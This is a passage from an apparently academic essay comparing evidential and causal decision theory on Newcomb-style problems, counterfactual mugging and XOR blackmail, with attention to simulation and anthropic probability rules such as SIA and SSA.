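The agent doesn't have to be certain that Omega runs such a simulation. Let *s* be the probability that, if the coin lands heads, Omega runs a simulation that has experiences and can't tell that it isn't real, and suppose it runs none on tails. Under SIA or minimal-class SSA, the odds of heads to tails are *s* to 1, so EDT recommends paying if *s* is above 1%. Under SSA over everyone in the story, *s* has to be above 2%. Someone who thinks functionalism is probably false could still easily conclude that she should pay. These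 thresholds are low because the reward is a hundred times the cost. If Omega offered only $150, *s* would have to be above two-thirds under SIA.

### A simulation that cares only for itself

The third premise has no such margin if the agent cares only about what happens to herself, whichever of the two she is. Suppose that Omega will switch off the simulation as soon as it has answered. If she is simulated, nothing she does will benefit her. If she is real, the coin landed tails and paying costs her $100. EDT therefore values paying at −$100 times her probability of being real, which is −$50 if that probability is one half. EDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

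In Newcomb's problem, a selfish agent who follows EDT still takes one box. If she is real, her choice is evidence about what the simulation did, and she will get the money in the box. If she has even odds of being real and the simulation matches her choice 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $990,000 = $495,000 to her, while taking both is worth 0.5 × $11,000 = $5,500. By contrast, selfishness removes EDT's reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, because only the simulated agent had that reason.

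Carlsmith discusses an idea, suggested by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson among others, that CDT can recommend taking one box if the agent might be a simulation. Suppose that she has even odds of being real or simulated, wants the real agent to have the money, and is 99% confident that either version of her would take one box. By CDT's calculation, taking one box is then worth $995,005 and taking both is worth $495,505. If she is instead selfish and 99% confident that either version would take both boxes, taking one is worth $5,000 and taking both is worth $5,500. CDT recommends both boxes to a selfish agent however confident she is about what the other version will do, because a selfish simulation gains nothing by getting Omega to fill the box.

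Neal thinks such selfishness would be bizarre, because the simulated agent has almost the same thoughts as the real one and never knows for sure that she isn't the real one. He even doubts that the attitude makes sense, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about "me" in such a narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future. Carlsmith finds this selfishness perfectly understandable, and points out that decision theorists don't usually object to what an agent wants.

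Carlsmith seems right that a decision theory should be able to advise selfish agents. But in counterfactual mugging, EDT can recommend paying even if a simulated agent cares only a little about the real one. Suppose the simulated agent values a dollar for the real one at *k* times a dollar for herself, and that Omega simulates only on heads, with probability *s*. Then under SIA, EDT recommends paying when *s* × *k* is above 1%. A 20% chance of such a simulation and a 10% weight on the real agent's money would be enough, since their product is 2%.

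Neal works through Newcomb's problem for an agent who wants the real participant to have the money. He assumes that she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and that whichever she is, the other version of her makes the same choice with probability *R*. The real participant's payoffs are then:

| | Real; simulation takes one box | Real; simulation takes both | Simulated; real one takes one box | Simulated; real one takes both |
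|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if she is real, but taking one is better by $1,000,000 if she is simulated. For CDT, taking one box is therefore better by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

whatever *R* is. For EDT it is better by 999,000*R*, which is about twice as much when the simulation is nearly perfect. Neal explains that CDT counts only what one version of her causes. EDT also counts what the other version probably does, and if both take one box, the total benefit is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

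Both theories recommend one box here, so the case doesn't favor either. Neal thinks it still weakens the argument for EDT. People find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, and he believes only simulation could make predictions that good. If so, CDT can account for that intuition too.

Carlsmith has other objections to relying on simulation. The possibility of being simulated doesn't help CDT in a prisoner's dilemma between two perfect copies of a selfish agent, each of whom can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. Being unsure which copy you are doesn't give you a causal reason to send the money, yet he thinks it would be crazy to keep the $1,000 when your copy is certain to do whatever you do. Omega might also predict your choice without simulating you, from your genes or by studying similar people. And when Carlsmith imagines playing Newcomb's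 problem repeatedly with toy money, he becomes convinced that taking one box is how to get the million, without wondering whether he is simulated.

These are good objections to using simulation as a general defence of CDT. They matter less for EDT, which recommends taking one box and cooperating with a perfect copy anyway. But the possibility of other prediction methods does matter in counterfactual mugging, because if Omega is just as accurate but uses a method that leaves the agent sure she is real, EDT again recommends refusing to pay after tails.

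### Counting the same loss twice

With a $10,000 reward, it hardly matters which rule the agent uses to work out the probability of heads. A smaller reward makes the choice important. Suppose that Omega simulates on either face, asks for $100 on tails and pays $150 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = $25

An agent who follows EDT and uses SIA hears "tails", gives heads a probability of 1/3, and calculates

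V(pay) = (1/3) × 150 − (2/3) × 100 = −$16.67

She refuses, although she would have committed herself to paying if someone had offered her the chance before the toss.

To see what went wrong, imagine 600 such games, half of them heads, in which everybody pays. The 300 heads games bring in $45,000 and the 300 tails games cost $30,000, for a total gain of $15,000. People hear "tails" 900 times: 300 times in heads games, where only the simulation hears it, and 600 times in tails games, where the real agent hears it too. The coin landed heads on 1/3 of these occasions, so SIA's 1/3 is correct as a proportion of them. But EDT counts the $100 loss on each of the 600 occasions in tails games, because whoever hears "tails" knows that the real agent will pay if she does. It therefore counts $60,000 of losses when the real agents lose only $30,000. It counts each gain only once, because only one person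 hears "tails" in a heads game.

CDT with SIA avoids this mistake. A simulated agent in a tails game doesn't cause the real one to pay, so CDT counts the $100 only on the occasions when the real agent is choosing:

(1/3) × 150 − (1/3) × 100 = $16.67

It recommends paying. So does EDT with minimal-class SSA, which gives heads a probability of 1/2 and values paying at $25, the same as before the toss. SIA accounts for the number of people in the agent's situation through the probabilities, and EDT accounts for it again by treating her choice as evidence of what the others do, so an agent who uses both counts that number twice.

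Doing neither also causes trouble. Suppose Omega reduces the reward to $60, so that a policy of paying loses $20 on average. Under minimal-class SSA, the agent has a probability of 1/2 of being simulated after heads, 1/4 of being simulated after tails and 1/4 of being real. CDT then values paying at 0.5 × 60 − 0.25 × 100 = $5 and recommends it. SSA over everyone in the story instead gives heads a probability of 1/3, even if Omega simulates only on heads, so both theories turn down the $150 game. This happens because the reference class is narrow. If it also included a few billion bystanders, one extra simulated person would hardly change its size, and the result would be very close to SIA's.

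Anyone who can create more copies can make the double counting much worse. In the case with the $10,000 reward and simulation only on heads, suppose that after tails a bystander runs 200 extra simulations of the agent hearing "tails", and nobody uses their answers. This doesn't change the coin, the rewards or Omega's prediction. But under SIA the agent now counts 201 people who hear "tails" if the coin lands tails and only one if it lands heads, so *h* falls to 1/202. An EDT agent values paying at −$50 and refuses, while CDT still recommends paying.

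Elga had a similar worry, that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats with experiences just like his own, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. The Defense Force could have responded with thousands of its own, and he with millions. This worry arises even without double counting, because the brains change who Dr. Evil should think he is, and each could itself be tortured.

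It is also unclear what counts as an extra person. Neal asks whether running the same program on two computers with identical inputs would produce two conscious beings or only one. If two, he asks whether a single computer that does every calculation twice to catch errors would also produce two. The answer affects the $150 game, because if the real agent and her simulation after tails were identical programs and counted as one observer, SIA would give heads a probability of 1/2 and EDT would pay.

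The researcher Paul Christiano describes double counting in a case without Omega, which DiGiovanni discusses. Someone gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time says that it is true. Christiano thinks she should clearly bet as someone who is 99% confident would. But suppose that the universe contains 100 copies of her, each with her own calculator, and that she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, only one does. Consider a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $999 if it is false. After updating on her calculator's answer, EDT values the bet at

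0.99 × 99 × $1 − 0.01 × 1 × $999 = $88.02

Taking this bet whenever she sees "true" would lose the group about $450 on average, since 0.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 999 = −450. EDT would even let her risk up to $9,801 to win $1, which makes sense only if she is about 99.99% confident that the statement is true. She has counted the calculator's answer twice, once in the probability that the statement is true and once in the number of copies who bet with her. Christiano concludes that an EDT agent shouldn't update her beliefs before calculating, because EDT's calculation already accounts for the evidence.

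Cooper and colleagues instead explore combining CDT with suitable beliefs about who one might be. They model a Newcomb predictor that is 75% accurate as one that tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails and fills the box at random on heads. The agent is then in a position like that of Sleeping Beauty, whom experimenters wake once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without letting her remember any earlier awakening. "Halfers", who think that waking up is no evidence about the coin, give a probability of 1/4 to being simulated. "Thirders", who think on waking that tails is twice as likely as heads, give 1/3. With either probability, CDT favours taking one box, which has the higher expected payoff by $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders.

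Economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that the policy that is best in advance is always among those CDT accepts, provided the agent reasons like a thirder and other things depend on her choice only because they contain exact copies of her. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to many problems without such copies. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does. Dorothea can treat Theodora as someone who runs three simulations of her and usually does what most of them do. Theodora makes her decision twice, which makes six simulations, so Dorothea gives only a 1/7 probability to being herself rather than a simulation. This partly answers Carlsmith's objection that many predictions don't involve simulation, but it is easier to accept as a mathematical model than as advice about what Dorothea should believe.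 The approach also fails in some problems where a tiny change in Dorothea's policy causes a sudden, large change in Theodora's.

CDT can also allow much worse policies. Suppose that, in the original $10,000 game, Omega runs three simulations on heads and goes with the majority. If the agent is sure that the others will refuse, her paying can't change the majority, so under CDT she should refuse. An agent who has always refused will go on refusing, although paying would be worth nearly $5,000 a game. EDT avoids this because her paying is evidence that the other simulations pay too. Neal finds that, in a similar version of Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to take both boxes at random about once in 6,000 games. The participant gains an average of eight cents over always taking one box, because two of the three simulations will hardly ever take both boxes in the same game.

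### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni defends EDT agents who update on their own existence and situation by SIA, or by SSA with a wide reference class. One charge against them is that they accept Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose that on Sunday Sleeping Beauty accepts a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, the experimenters offer her another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she follows EDT and uses SIA, heads has a probability of 1/3, and she knows that on tails she will take the bet on both awakenings. The new bet is therefore worth

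(1/3) × (−19) + (2/3) × 2 × 6 = $1.67

She accepts, and loses $2 in all, whether the coin landed heads (17 − 19) or tails (−14 + 12).

DiGiovanni replies that what she should do depends on whether she can commit herself. If she can make a binding plan on Sunday, under EDT she should take only the first bet, which risks a loss but doesn't guarantee one. If she can't, she has to choose on waking, based on what she believes then. A plan that she would have rejected on Sunday isn't among her options. He compares this with an agent who should commit to paying in counterfactual mugging if she gets the chance, but shouldn't pay if she is "born into" the problem after tails.

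This reply is less comfortable for an agent in the $150 game than for Nesov's agent. Nesov's agent refuses because she knows she can no longer win anything. An agent who might be simulated can still win the $150 for the real agent, and refuses only because of how her probabilities combine with her evidence about the other version of her. DiGiovanni can answer that both parts of her calculation are correct. The coin did land tails on two-thirds of the occasions when people hear what she has heard, and if she pays, the real agent does pay. He sees no reason in principle why she shouldn't take both facts into account.

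He also argues that changing how she forms beliefs would be an odd remedy. Whether SIA leads to double counting depends on her decision theory and on what she cares about. It does for an EDT agent who wants the real agent to have money, but not for a CDT agent. If she chose her beliefs to prevent it, she would have to change her probability of heads whenever she changed her mind about CDT, even though the coin and her evidence were the same. DiGiovanni thinks that beliefs need their own justification, and that there are reasonable arguments for SIA and wide-class SSA. This is a strong reply to the claim that double counting shows SIA is false. It is less effective against Christiano's proposal, since an agent could keep SIA's probabilities as her beliefs and use others to decide what to do.

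Refusing to update doesn't always prevent losses either. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, a fair coin determines how many of the ten people in a room get red jackets: one chosen at random on heads, or all ten on tails. Everyone with a red jacket can take a bet that, say, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If they all accept, the group wins $5 on heads and loses $10 on tails, an average loss of $2.50. A selfish agent who uses minimal-class SSA learns nothing about the coin from her red jacket, values the bet at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = $2, and accepts. Under SIA, the probability of heads is 1/11, so she refuses.

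DiGiovanni admits that his view has another strange consequence, which critics call managing the anthropic news. Suppose a woman has a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning, and arranges for someone to make 99 perfect copies of her while she sleeps if it wins. When she wakes, there are 100 people in her situation if the ticket won and one if it lost, so under SIA the probability that it won is about 50%. Before she goes to sleep, she can foresee that the arrangement will make her much more optimistic in the morning, though it doesn't affect the draw. DiGiovanni finds this quite counterintuitive, but no worse in kind than other cases in which EDT recommends acts that are evidence of a good outcome but don't cause it.

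## Whether the correlation belongs to the set-up or to EDT

DiGiovanni's lottery case seems to count against EDT, just as the million dollars in Newcomb's problem seems to count in its favour. But someone could object that EDT deserves neither the blame nor the credit, because it didn't supply the correlation in either case. Step by step, the objection is:

1. EDT takes the agent's probabilities and observations as inputs.
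2. Its formula doesn't specify what those probabilities are, so it doesn't specify what is correlated with her acts.
3. In problems about Omega, the set-up specifies this, by stipulating how accurate Omega is or that it runs a simulation.
4. The correlation between her act and the simulation is therefore no part of EDT.
5. EDT therefore deserves neither credit nor blame for what the correlation leads to.

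The first two steps come from Yudkowsky and Soares. They describe EDT as a programmable procedure that takes in probabilities and observations, calculates the expected utility of each act and picks the act with the highest. They add that the formula does not specify how to build a consistent set of probabilities. The other steps are a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the last one, since they think EDT has a serious fault.

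They also show how much EDT's recommendation depends on the agent's probabilities. In their version of EDT, an agent ignores any act to which she gives a probability of 0, so if she is certain that she will take one box, she does, and likewise if she is certain that she will take both. They see Eells's tickle defence as a way of constructing the probabilities so that one-boxing has a probability of 0. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can therefore both use EDT's formula correctly in Newcomb's problem.

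### The same probabilities, used differently

EDT can still deserve credit or blame for how it uses a correlation from the set-up. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an EDT agent and a CDT agent who have the same probabilities in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is right 99% of the time. The CDT agent also has a diagram of what causes what. Both agree that people who take one box nearly always find the million. But only the EDT agent uses this correlation when choosing, so she takes one box while the CDT agent takes both.

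The difference is starker in Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper made popular. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death has already written down where to find her, and always predicts correctly. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her. She can also buy a truly random coin for $1, and letting it choose the city would give her an even chance of avoiding Death.

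Under EDT, staying is worth nothing, fleeing is worth −$1,000, and the coin is worth

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499,499

so she buys it. A CDT agent is just as sure that Death will be wherever she goes, but when she compares the cities she holds Death's location fixed. On one proposal for how such an agent should settle her beliefs, she ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay, and so 50.05% confident that Death will be in Damascus. CDT then values staying and fleeing at $499,500 each, and she turns down the coin to save a dollar.

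Both agents believe in the correlation, and their decision theories determine whether they act on it. The objection is right that EDT doesn't create the correlation, but it doesn't follow that EDT plays no part in the result.

Newcomb's problem supports EDT less than it first seems to, though. An agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory also takes one box, although she doesn't treat her act as evidence. So someone who is sure that taking one box is right has a reason to reject CDT, but not yet to prefer EDT to its other rivals.

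### When the set-up leaves the correlation open

Many problems don't come with a stated accuracy. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) compares Newcomb's problem to voting. Voting takes time, and Alice's own vote will almost certainly not decide the election. But some people have argued that her decision changes what she should predict about people like her, and that this can greatly raise the probability that her candidate wins.

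How much a supporter's vote raises the probability that her candidate wins depends on who counts as being like her. Suppose her candidate and the rival have equally many supporters, and half of the rival's supporters will vote. She thinks turnout among her candidate's supporters is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. Voting costs her $10, and a win would be worth $5,000 to her. If she sees herself as a typical supporter, her candidate has a 60% chance of winning if she votes and a 40% chance if she stays at home. Under EDT, voting is then worth 0.2 × $5,000 − $10 = $990 more to her than staying at home.

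Now suppose she thinks only twenty other supporters reason as she does. Her vote is then evidence about those twenty votes, which almost certainly won't matter either, so EDT recommends staying at home. It recommends the same if she thinks that whatever brings her to the polls will bring out the rival's supporters in equal numbers. Her vote is then evidence of a high turnout, but not of who will win.

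Some problems don't specify whether the agents' choices are correlated, even when the agent knows exactly who the others are. Suppose two strangers who follow EDT play a prisoner's dilemma. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If each expects the other's choice to match her own, both cooperate and their choices do match. If each is sure that the other will defect regardless of her own choice, both defect, and neither sees any evidence that her expectation was wrong.

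*Anthropic decision theory*, a technical report on choices by agents who may not know which observer they are, calls beliefs like the first one "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how one's decision relates to other people's that are true if people believe them. The strangers would be much richer if they believed in the link. But EDT ranks their acts by the beliefs they already have, so it can't recommend adopting a more profitable belief.

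A defender of EDT can reply that Alice doesn't choose who is like her. She should use all her evidence about other voters, and if the story omits that evidence, the story is incomplete. CDT also needs a diagram of causes that its formula doesn't supply, and functional decision theory needs a diagram of what depends on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out how to construct the latter perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Gaps in a story are also harmless if every way of filling them leads to the same act. For example, EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem whether Omega's accuracy is 60% or 99%.

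This reply is fair, but the gaps still cause more trouble for EDT than for CDT. A CDT agent can decide whether to vote without asking how many people think like her, but Alice can't use EDT until she has an answer. The objection's third step covers only problems about Omega. It couldn't be extended to cases like Alice's, where the correlation comes from her own judgement about which people are similar to her rather than from the set-up, and sensible people could disagree about that judgement.

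### Accuracy for people in general

Even a stated accuracy may not apply to the person who is deciding. Suppose it rained on 30 of the last 100 days, and people carried umbrellas on 27 of the rainy days and 7 of the dry ones. It rained on 79% of the days with umbrellas and on under 5% of the days without. Someone who is about to leave a windowless office, and has seen no forecast, would be foolish to leave her umbrella behind on the grounds that it rarely rained when people carried none. Other people's umbrellas were correlated with rain because those people had looked outside. She hasn't, so her probability of rain is 30% whether or not she takes the umbrella. If she uses that figure, EDT gives the sensible answer.

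EDT's formula doesn't prevent an agent from using the wrong probabilities. CDT has an advantage here, because anyone who draws a causal diagram will notice that people look at the sky before they pick up an umbrella. An EDT agent has to think of this herself when she works out her probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smoking problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking is unfair to EDT, because it gives the EDT agent false probabilities. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. For the correlation to be real, the agent would have to live among people who decide in some other way, and know neither this nor her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers stop using the problem.

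The same worry applies to Omega's record, as Neal's condition on what the participant knows suggested. Suppose that Omega has played with 1,000 EDT agents, that all of them took one box, and that 990 found the million. An Omega that predicts well would produce this record, but so would one that puts the million in 99% of boxes at random. With the random Omega, taking both boxes yields $991,000 on average and taking one yields $990,000. The agents can't tell from this record which Omega they are facing, because none of them took both boxes.

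Information about Omega's method can settle the question. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6,288 + 1,048. Anyone who sees 7,336 on one can be almost certain that the other shows it too, even without a record of how often the two have agreed. If Omega simulates the agent's whole deliberation, she has a similar reason to expect a match whatever she decides. A simulation therefore supports the correlation much better than a list of past successes does, at least for an agent with good reason to believe the simulation is accurate.

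### Correlations that don't depend on the decision

The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how EDT treats correlations, not just about bad data. They argue that EDT takes too many correlations into account and CDT too few. When an EDT agent imagines an act, she imagines that everything correlated with it changes too, even if no mechanism would make that happen.

Their own theory takes Omega's predictions into account because they depend on the agent's decision procedure, but it ignores the smoker's lesion, whose correlation with smoking is merely statistical. For example, two calculators working out the same sum in Paris and Tokyo must give the same answer. But if both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green. As a test, they ask what a CDT agent would pay to commit herself in advance. Before Omega makes its prediction, she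 would gladly bind herself to taking one box, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

EDT can't draw this distinction. Yudkowsky and Soares can turn their probabilities for Newcomb's problem into probabilities for the smoking problem just by changing the labels, so that "takes both boxes" becomes "smokes" and "empty" becomes "dead". EDT gives matching advice because the numbers are the same. Anyone who thinks people should both take one box and smoke would have to change the numbers to get both answers from EDT.

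In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the earlier cosmic-ray example, the agent's numbers are right, so the objection one might raise to the smoking problem, that its numbers are wrong, does not apply. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, and must pay $1,000 for a medical check-up if a ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would have done. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her and that she will end up $900 poorer. EDT therefore recommends the $1. Because she follows this recommendation, her belief that she almost always takes the $1 stays true.

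If she had instead started out almost certain that she would take the $100, taking the $1 would have been a sign of a cosmic ray, and EDT would have recommended the $100. Either belief would confirm itself, like the strangers' beliefs about each other, but one of them costs her $99. The problem doesn't specify which belief she starts with. So the correlation comes from her beliefs about herself, and she can't escape it by following EDT. A CDT agent would take the $100 in either case.

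### Paying to make bad news less informative

Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case in which the agent has accurate probabilities and needs no unusual beliefs about himself. A gang has abducted John and tossed a fair coin. They will release him on heads and torture him on tails. While he waits, a light flashes in each of two rounds. The light is red with a probability of 90% on tails and 10% on heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The gang then erases his memory of the round. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he has just seen red.

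Paying can't help him, but EDT recommends it because torture is less likely given that he pays. If he doesn't pay, the red light makes torture 90% likely. If he does pay, the light he sees might be one he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence about the coin.

To get exact numbers, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second fair coin that determines whether the bright light comes first and the dim one second, or the other way round. John sees a dim red light. Imagine 4,000 prisoners in his position, of whom 2,000 will be tortured:

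| | See dim red and face torture | See dim red and go free | Probability of torture, given dim red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 1,800 | 200 | 0.900 |
| Everybody pays on seeing red | 1,890 | 290 | 0.867 |

If everybody pays, another 180 prisoners see a dim red light, and half of them were going to be released anyway. This makes a dim red light less worrying without saving anyone. John will pay at most $2, and EDT counts paying as lowering his probability of torture by 3.3 percentage points. EDT therefore recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

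The second coin is there because of a dispute about self-location. Some philosophers think John should learn from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once. On this view, in the original version without bright and dim lights, his probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. Minimal-class SSA gives the same result, whereas SIA gives 0.867 and 0.900 for the original version, as in the table. When one light is bright and the other dim, John can't have the same experience twice, and both approaches give a lower probability of torture if he pays.

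Unlike the smoking problem, this case doesn't rely on false statistics. The tickle defence doesn't help, because what matters is whether John pays, not what he feels inclined to do. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that CDT and functional decision theory both tell him not to pay. They also turn the usual argument for one-boxing against EDT. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT can ask why followers of CDT aren't rich. Here, people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and have less money.

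This is a strong case against ordinary EDT. An EDT agent who chose a policy before seeing any light wouldn't pay, because the probability of torture would be one half under either policy and paying would only cost her money. So John goes wrong both by treating his act as evidence and by doing so after updating on a light whose meaning depends on how he acts.

### XOR blackmail

Isaacs and Levinstein think another problem, XOR blackmail, supports the same charge, but less strongly because it needs an exotic predictor. XOR blackmail has the same structure as Soares and Fallenstein's case of the stock-trading agent and the researcher. "XOR" means "exclusive or", where exactly one of two statements is true.

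In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if it sent her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. The agent knows all this, and the letter has arrived.

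EDT's calculation is short. If she pays, there are no termites, and if she refuses, there are. So

V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000

and she pays. Now suppose that 1% of houses like hers have termites, and compare the two policies before any letter arrives. If her policy is to pay, she gets the letter whenever she has no termites. If her policy is to refuse, she gets it only when she has them. The expected values are

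W(pay) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990

W(refuse) = 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,000

Paying is the worse policy by $990 because, as in the stock-trading case, it brings the agent more letters without making the bad outcome any less likely.

With these stakes, EDT recommends paying as long as the predictor correctly predicts the agent's response more than about 51.3% of the time. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, for example, an agent who has the letter expects to lose $2,121 if she pays and $83,333 if she refuses.

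Yudkowsky and Soares group this failure with the one in the smoking problem, but their phrase about correlations without a mechanism doesn't fit it very well, because the predictor's selection of who gets the letter is a mechanism. Before the letter arrives, whether she would pay is no evidence about termites. Once she has the letter, it is conclusive evidence, because the predictor wouldn't have sent it to someone who has termites and would pay. Their distinction between kinds of dependence fits better. Her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether her house has termites, so under functional decision theory she should refuse. She should also refuse under CDT, because paying can't get rid of termites.

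EDT's defenders might blame the set-up. A reader of Treutlein's essay, titled *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* on LessWrong, argued that losing money to blackmailers doesn't show that EDT is a bad theory. The reader's reasoning was that blackmail is essentially a violent attack, and that attackers who hated causal decision theorists could make CDT do badly too.

The comparison doesn't fit this predictor, who neither attacks EDT agents in particular nor threatens anyone. The predictor considers only what a person would do with the letter, so a CDT agent who paid by mistake would get the same letters as an EDT agent. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. That case is much more like an attack, and both EDT and CDT recommend paying in it, whereas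 only EDT recommends paying in response to the letter about termites.

The objection is right that the correlation comes from the set-up. Anyone who accepts the story has to believe that a person who gets the letter and pays has no termites, and this would be true even if everyone followed EDT. But CDT agents accept the same correlation and still keep their $1,000, so the mistake is in how EDT uses the correlation, not in the probabilities.

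### If the predictor simulates the reader

The calculation changes if the predictor works by simulating someone who reads the letter. Suppose it always runs this simulation, whether or not there are termites, and that the simulated agent has experiences, can't tell that she is simulated, and cares about the real agent's money. An agent who reads the letter can no longer conclude that the predictor sent it, because she might be the simulated agent, who reads the letter in every case.

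How many people read the letter depends on whether there are termites and on what the agent does:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | 1 reader: the simulation | 2 readers: the simulation and the real agent |
| She refuses | 2 readers: the simulation and the real agent | 1 reader: the simulation |

Under minimal-class SSA, she rules out only the possibilities in which nobody reads the letter. Somebody reads it in all four possibilities, so she learns nothing about the termites, and the probability that she has them is 1% whatever she does. Her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so EDT recommends refusing.

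Under SIA, she weights each possibility by the number of readers. The probability of termites is then

if she pays: (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2) ≈ 0.5%

if she refuses: (0.01 × 2) / (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 2%

Her expected loss is about $6,000 if she pays and about $19,800 if she refuses, so EDT still recommends paying. SSA gives the same figures when the reference class is everyone in the story, because the story always contains two people and the share who read the letter is therefore proportional to the number who read it.

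| | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation, after reading the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| Simulation, SIA or SSA over everyone in the story | about $6,000 | about $19,800 | Pay |
| Simulation, minimal-class SSA | $10,990 | $10,000 | Refuse |
| Choosing a policy before the letter | $10,990 | $10,000 | Refuse |

Treutlein explains that such uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless" because an agent who doesn't yet know her position in the problem reasons from a more impartial point of view. The figures fit this well, since they show the agent becoming more updateless but not always fully so. Under SIA, the possibility of being simulated cuts the advantage of paying from $999,000 to about $13,800, and only minimal-class SSA brings the agent to the updateless answer. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's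 problem* goes further, suggesting that in bets with a predictor, the possibility of being in the predictor's simulation would make both EDT and CDT agents updateless, and therefore rich. That doesn't hold in this letter for an EDT agent who uses SIA.

Even under minimal-class SSA, EDT recommends refusing only if the agent is more than about 95% confident that the predictor simulates people rather than using some other infallible method. In the $10,000 version of counterfactual mugging, a 1% chance of a simulation was enough to change EDT's advice. Here, a million dollars is at stake, so even a small chance that she is real and the letter is conclusive evidence makes paying look better.

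The simulated agent also has to care about the real one's money. If she cares only about herself, whether she is the real agent or the simulated one, she expects under minimal-class SSA to lose $495 by paying and $5,000 by refusing. EDT recommends paying even if she is certain that the predictor simulates her.

If she follows EDT and uses minimal-class SSA, the predictor's method, which is part of the set-up, determines whether she pays. If she follows EDT and knows that the predictor simulates her, her theory of self-location determines this. The set-up specifies how many people read the letter in each case, but not how to weight those cases, so even a complete description of the predictor doesn't settle her probabilities.

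If she is simulated and uses SIA, whether she pays depends on her decision theory. The probability of termites is about 1.5 percentage points lower if she pays, and under EDT that difference is worth roughly $14,800, far more than the payment. A CDT agent who uses SIA can agree about these probabilities and still refuse, because paying does not affect the termites. An agent who uses updateless EDT also refuses, because paying was not evidence about termites before she read the letter.
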